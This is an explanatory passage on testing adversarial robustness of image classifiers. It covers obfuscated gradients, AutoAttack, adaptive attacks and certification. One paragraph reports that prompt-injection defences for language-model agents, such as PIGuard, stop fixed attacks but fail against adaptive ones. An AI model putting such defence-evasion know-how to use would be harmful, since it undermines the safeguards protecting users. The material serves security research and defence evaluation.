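The perturbation set of an image is far too large to search completely, so an evaluator runs an attack and measures the loss at the point it returns. That point belongs to the set, so its loss can't exceed the highest loss in the set. Every attack therefore gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk, and the accuracy measured under the attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Testing more images doesn't remove this bias, because an attack can only miss errors, whereas an ordinary test error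 can be too high or too low.

Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as the true risk minus the attack's estimate of it. For the single input in the rounded example, the true risk is 1 and PGD's estimate is 0, so the obscurity is 1. With the identity as a stand-in for rounding, PGD finds the error and the obscurity drops to 0, although the model hasn't changed.

An evaluator cannot directly measure obscurity, the gap between a model's true adversarial risk and the risk an attack estimates, without knowing the true risk. But the evaluator can ask in advance whether an attack would find an adversarial example if one existed. A gradient-based attack would not find one if the function's gradient is zero.

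### Defences that looked strong in 2018

Uesato and colleagues repeated earlier tests of several defences, then tested the same defences with attacks they expected to work better. The table gives the accuracy under each attack. The perturbation limit was 2/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Data | Earlier type of test | New attack | Accuracy: earlier / new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
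| JPEG compression | ImageNet | Transfer | SPSA | 15% / 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Transfer | SPSA | 75% / 10% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet | Transfer | PGD on the whole model | 75% / 0% |
| Random resizing | ImageNet | Transfer | Gradients over random sizes | 36% / 1% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | PGD | SPSA | 47% / 51% |

The guided denoiser had won a competition in which it faced more than 100 attacks, none designed with knowledge of the defence. It is differentiable from end to end, so PGD could follow its gradient directly. SPSA was useful for the two defences whose gradients were missing or vanishingly small. Its result on PixelDefend is close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues obtained with BPDA at about the same limit. Uesato and colleagues warned that PixelDefend's slowness might still be hiding some errors that a longer attack could find.

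Adversarial training remained effective against SPSA, which found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues took this as evidence, though far from conclusive, that PGD is nearly the best attack on such networks. Later attacks did somewhat better. In 2020, Croce and Hein reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network under attack from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

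### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that often accompany obfuscated gradients. Each is a result that a well-designed gradient attack shouldn't produce:

- Attacks with less access do better than attacks with full access. Someone with full access can run every score or label attack too, so the best full-access attack can't be weaker. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, call this a strong indication that a defence is obfuscating its gradient.
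- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps. Many small steps can reach any point that one large step can, and they can correct their direction on the way.
- Without a limit on the perturbation, some attacks still fail. An attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class.
- A larger limit doesn't raise the success rate. The larger perturbation set contains the whole of the smaller one, and usually more errors.
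- Random points turn out to be adversarial where the gradient attack found nothing. A useful gradient should do better than guessing.

The third sign can appear even with a finite limit. On images with values from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, which the model must assign to a single class. With ten equally common classes, true accuracy under attack can't exceed 10%, so a higher measured accuracy means the attack is failing.

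Raising an attack's perturbation limit should not raise a network's accuracy, because every change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one. Violations of this rule can be small and easy to overlook. In tests by Gai and colleagues, one network kept 14.0% accuracy under Square Attack with an L2 limit of 2, and 16.3% with a limit of 3. If both tests used the same images, the attack with the larger limit must have missed errors that the attack with the smaller limit found.

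These signs show that an attack is weak, but not why, because a badly chosen step size or a bug can produce the same results as a masked gradient.

### Why passing the checklist isn't enough

The absence of all five signs does not prove that a defence is genuine, though some researchers began to treat it as proof. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add, and it shows none of the five signs.

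Researchers trained versions of a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, using adversarial training with ε = 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, the network without noise was 50.9% accurate and the standard noisy version was 60.6% accurate. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, showing that the noise had reduced its robustness despite the higher accuracy under the first attack. The same reversal occurred in all five noisy ResNet variants and all three vision transformer variants, at both perturbation limits tested.

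The checklist probably missed the problem because the noise weakened the gradient without destroying it. More steps and larger limits still helped the attack, so every comparison came out in the expected order. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but acknowledge this may not catch every case.

The noise may also have made the training less effective. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a network trained against a weak attack won't resist a stronger one, and here the noise was also present during the training attack.

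### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators wouldn't have to choose and tune attacks themselves. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
2. Auto-PGD on a ratio of scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also aimed at nine classes.
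4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

Very large scores, like those defensive distillation produces, can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero without changing any prediction. To counter this simple form of masking, the second attack uses a ratio of scores. It subtracts the target class's score from the correct class's score, then divides the result by the difference between the highest score and the average of the third- and fourth-highest. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change this ratio.

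Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it can test models for which no loss function gives a useful gradient. The table shows the accuracy (%) of four networks under each attack. The perturbation limit was about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

| Network | Originally reported | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, score ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
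| CIFAR-10, very large scores | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

FAB found no errors on the third network beyond those the network already made on unaltered images, while Square Attack found the most. On 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the original papers reported in every case but one, where it came within 0.03 points. In 13 cases the difference was more than 10 points. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

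### What an adaptive attack adds

An adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence, can find errors that a fixed suite of attacks such as AutoAttack misses. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the network's scores jump repeatedly even when the input changes by less than 0.1%. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope over a wider region, using 20,000 random points at each of 100 steps. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16%, compared with 18.5% under AutoAttack, though the two results may come from different trained copies. It also took about two million evaluations per image, more than any general-purpose suite would use.

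The attacks in a fixed suite can also optimize the wrong objective. One defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to each input and checking whether the scores shifted unusually. PGD tends to produce images that the model misclassifies with abnormally high confidence, while attacks that minimize the change stop close to the decision boundary, where noise easily alters the prediction. Either property reveals that the image is adversarial. The defence's creators claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks.

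Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The model misclassified all the altered images, and the detector caught only 17% of them, or 10% in a version with more kinds of noise. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. AutoAttack would not have included this approach, because once an image is misclassified, its attacks either stop taking the image's scores into account or push them further in the wrong direction.

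Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, nearly all of which had already faced some kind of adaptive attack. The original evaluators had often reused an attack designed for an older defence. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

### AI agents as evaluators

AI agents have since automated part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. An agent counts as breaking a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half its original level. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the published implementations.

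In the version presented at a conference later that year, Carlini and colleagues reported that a group of agents together broke 37% of the published implementations and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Newer models can probably break more.

Many of the failures are weak evidence about the defences. The agent that broke 21% made only 22 of the 51 implementations differentiable. None of the agents in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that the old version doesn't contain.

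Tests of language models also show that defences can stop fixed attacks but fail against adaptive ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences against malicious instructions hidden in the text that an agent reads. One defence, PIGuard, blocked all of the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded. Of five defences that stopped the fixed attacks almost completely, only Progent also withstood the adaptive ones. *Claudini* (2026) argues that attacks designed by AI agents should become the minimum test. A defence that passes such a test could still be vulnerable, since *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human experts routinely succeed where automated attacks have failed.

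### Evaluating a model that contains a solver

An evaluator of OTAD, the classifier that solves an optimization problem for every prediction, must choose which part to attack and how. On MNIST, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, cut OTAD's accuracy to 41.6%, while PGD with a substitute gradient left it at 94.7%. A derivative-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one is the first warning sign on the checklist.

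The substitute gradient may not fully explain the gap between the PGD and Square Attack results. Gai and colleagues also tested SOC+, a network with an ordinary gradient and no solver, and found an even larger gap: it kept 94.9% accuracy under PGD but only 26.1% under Square Attack. Their PGD settings were therefore probably too weak for both models. Their third attack, a general derivative-free optimizer, was limited to 850 evaluations, barely more than one per pixel of an MNIST digit.

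The choice of target mattered even more on CIFAR-10, where the L2 limit was 0.5.

| Version of OTAD | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| With the solver | PGD with a substitute gradient | 86.1% |
| With a network imitating the solver | AutoAttack | 76.3% |
| With the solver | PGD on the network that finds neighbours | 9.5% |

By the lower-bound argument, the first figure is irrelevant once the third is known. The solver version is at most 9.5% accurate against an attacker with full access. Gai and colleagues note that the attack is difficult if the neighbour-finding network is secret, but this assumes a weaker attacker than one with full access.

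The second figure supports their view that OTAD does more than hide its gradient, and it compares well with the 71.7% of the best adversarially trained network in the same test. But AutoAttack's gradient attacks can't differentiate through the choice of neighbours, so they can miss OTAD's weakest part. Another version, which finds neighbours with an attention block, kept 60.4% accuracy under PGD but only 31.3% under AutoAttack.

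Gai and colleagues also trained the imitation network on ordinary features instead of the solver's answers, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 76.3% to 65.8%. They concluded that the robustness comes primarily from the optimization problem, but by these figures it accounts for only about 10 points. A better test would attack the neighbour search and the classifier together and check every result on the real solver.

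### Proving that no adversarial example exists

Some methods can settle the question by covering the whole perturbation set. Integer programming suits models made of flat pieces, because it replaces each jump with a yes-or-no variable. In the rounded worked example, x1 always rounds to 0.5. Let b be 1 if x2 rounds up to 0.5 and 0 if it rounds down to 0.25. The problem is then to minimize

margin = 0.15 − 0.25·b,

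subject to 0.375·b ≤ x2 ≤ 0.375 + 0.025·b and 0.2 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.4.

The solution is b = 1, with a margin of −0.10, which gives an adversarial example. With ε = 0.07, x2 can't exceed 0.37, so b must be 0 and the lowest margin is 0.15. This proves that no adversarial example exists within 0.07, which a failed PGD attack cannot prove.

For an ensemble of decision trees, the program has a variable for each threshold and each leaf. It selects exactly one leaf per tree, requires the selected leaves to agree with the thresholds, and adds up their values. A binarised network, whose neurons output only +1 or −1, needs one variable per neuron. The zero gradients that stop PGD don't affect this method, but the number of combinations can make large models impractical to solve. Even if the solver runs out of time, it may have proved that the margin stays positive, which is enough to rule out a successful attack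 within the allowed perturbations.

A certified bound is a number that the margin can't fall below, and calculating one is faster than finding the margin's exact minimum. In the original worked example without rounding, the margin starts at 0.10 and can fall by at most 3ε, so it stays positive for any ε below 0.033. In a deep network, such bounds are often too low because the calculation doesn't fully account for how values depend on each other. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, treating the two terms of x − x as independent gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. A failed certificate therefore doesn't prove that a model is vulnerable.

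Randomized smoothing can certify even a non-differentiable model, using only its labels. It adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p above one half, no L2 change smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified distance is 0.32. The guarantee applies to the vote, not the original model, and it has a small chance of being wrong because p is estimated from samples.

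A certificate and an attack together can narrow the range in which a model's true accuracy under attack must lie. For one MNIST network with an L∞ limit of 0.3, Croce and Hein cite a proven accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced the measured accuracy to 93.96%. The true figure must lie between these two, which differ by 64 images out of 10,000. The network's creators had reported 96.38% under attack, which was at least 2.42 percentage points too high.

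On harder images, networks designed for certification have been less accurate than adversarially trained ones. One such network, SOC+, limits how much its scores can change when the input changes, so if the top score leads by a large enough margin, small changes to the input can't change the answer. In Gai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, SOC+ was 77.8% accurate on unaltered images and 41.8% accurate under AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained network scored 89.4% and 71.7%, but had no such guarantee.
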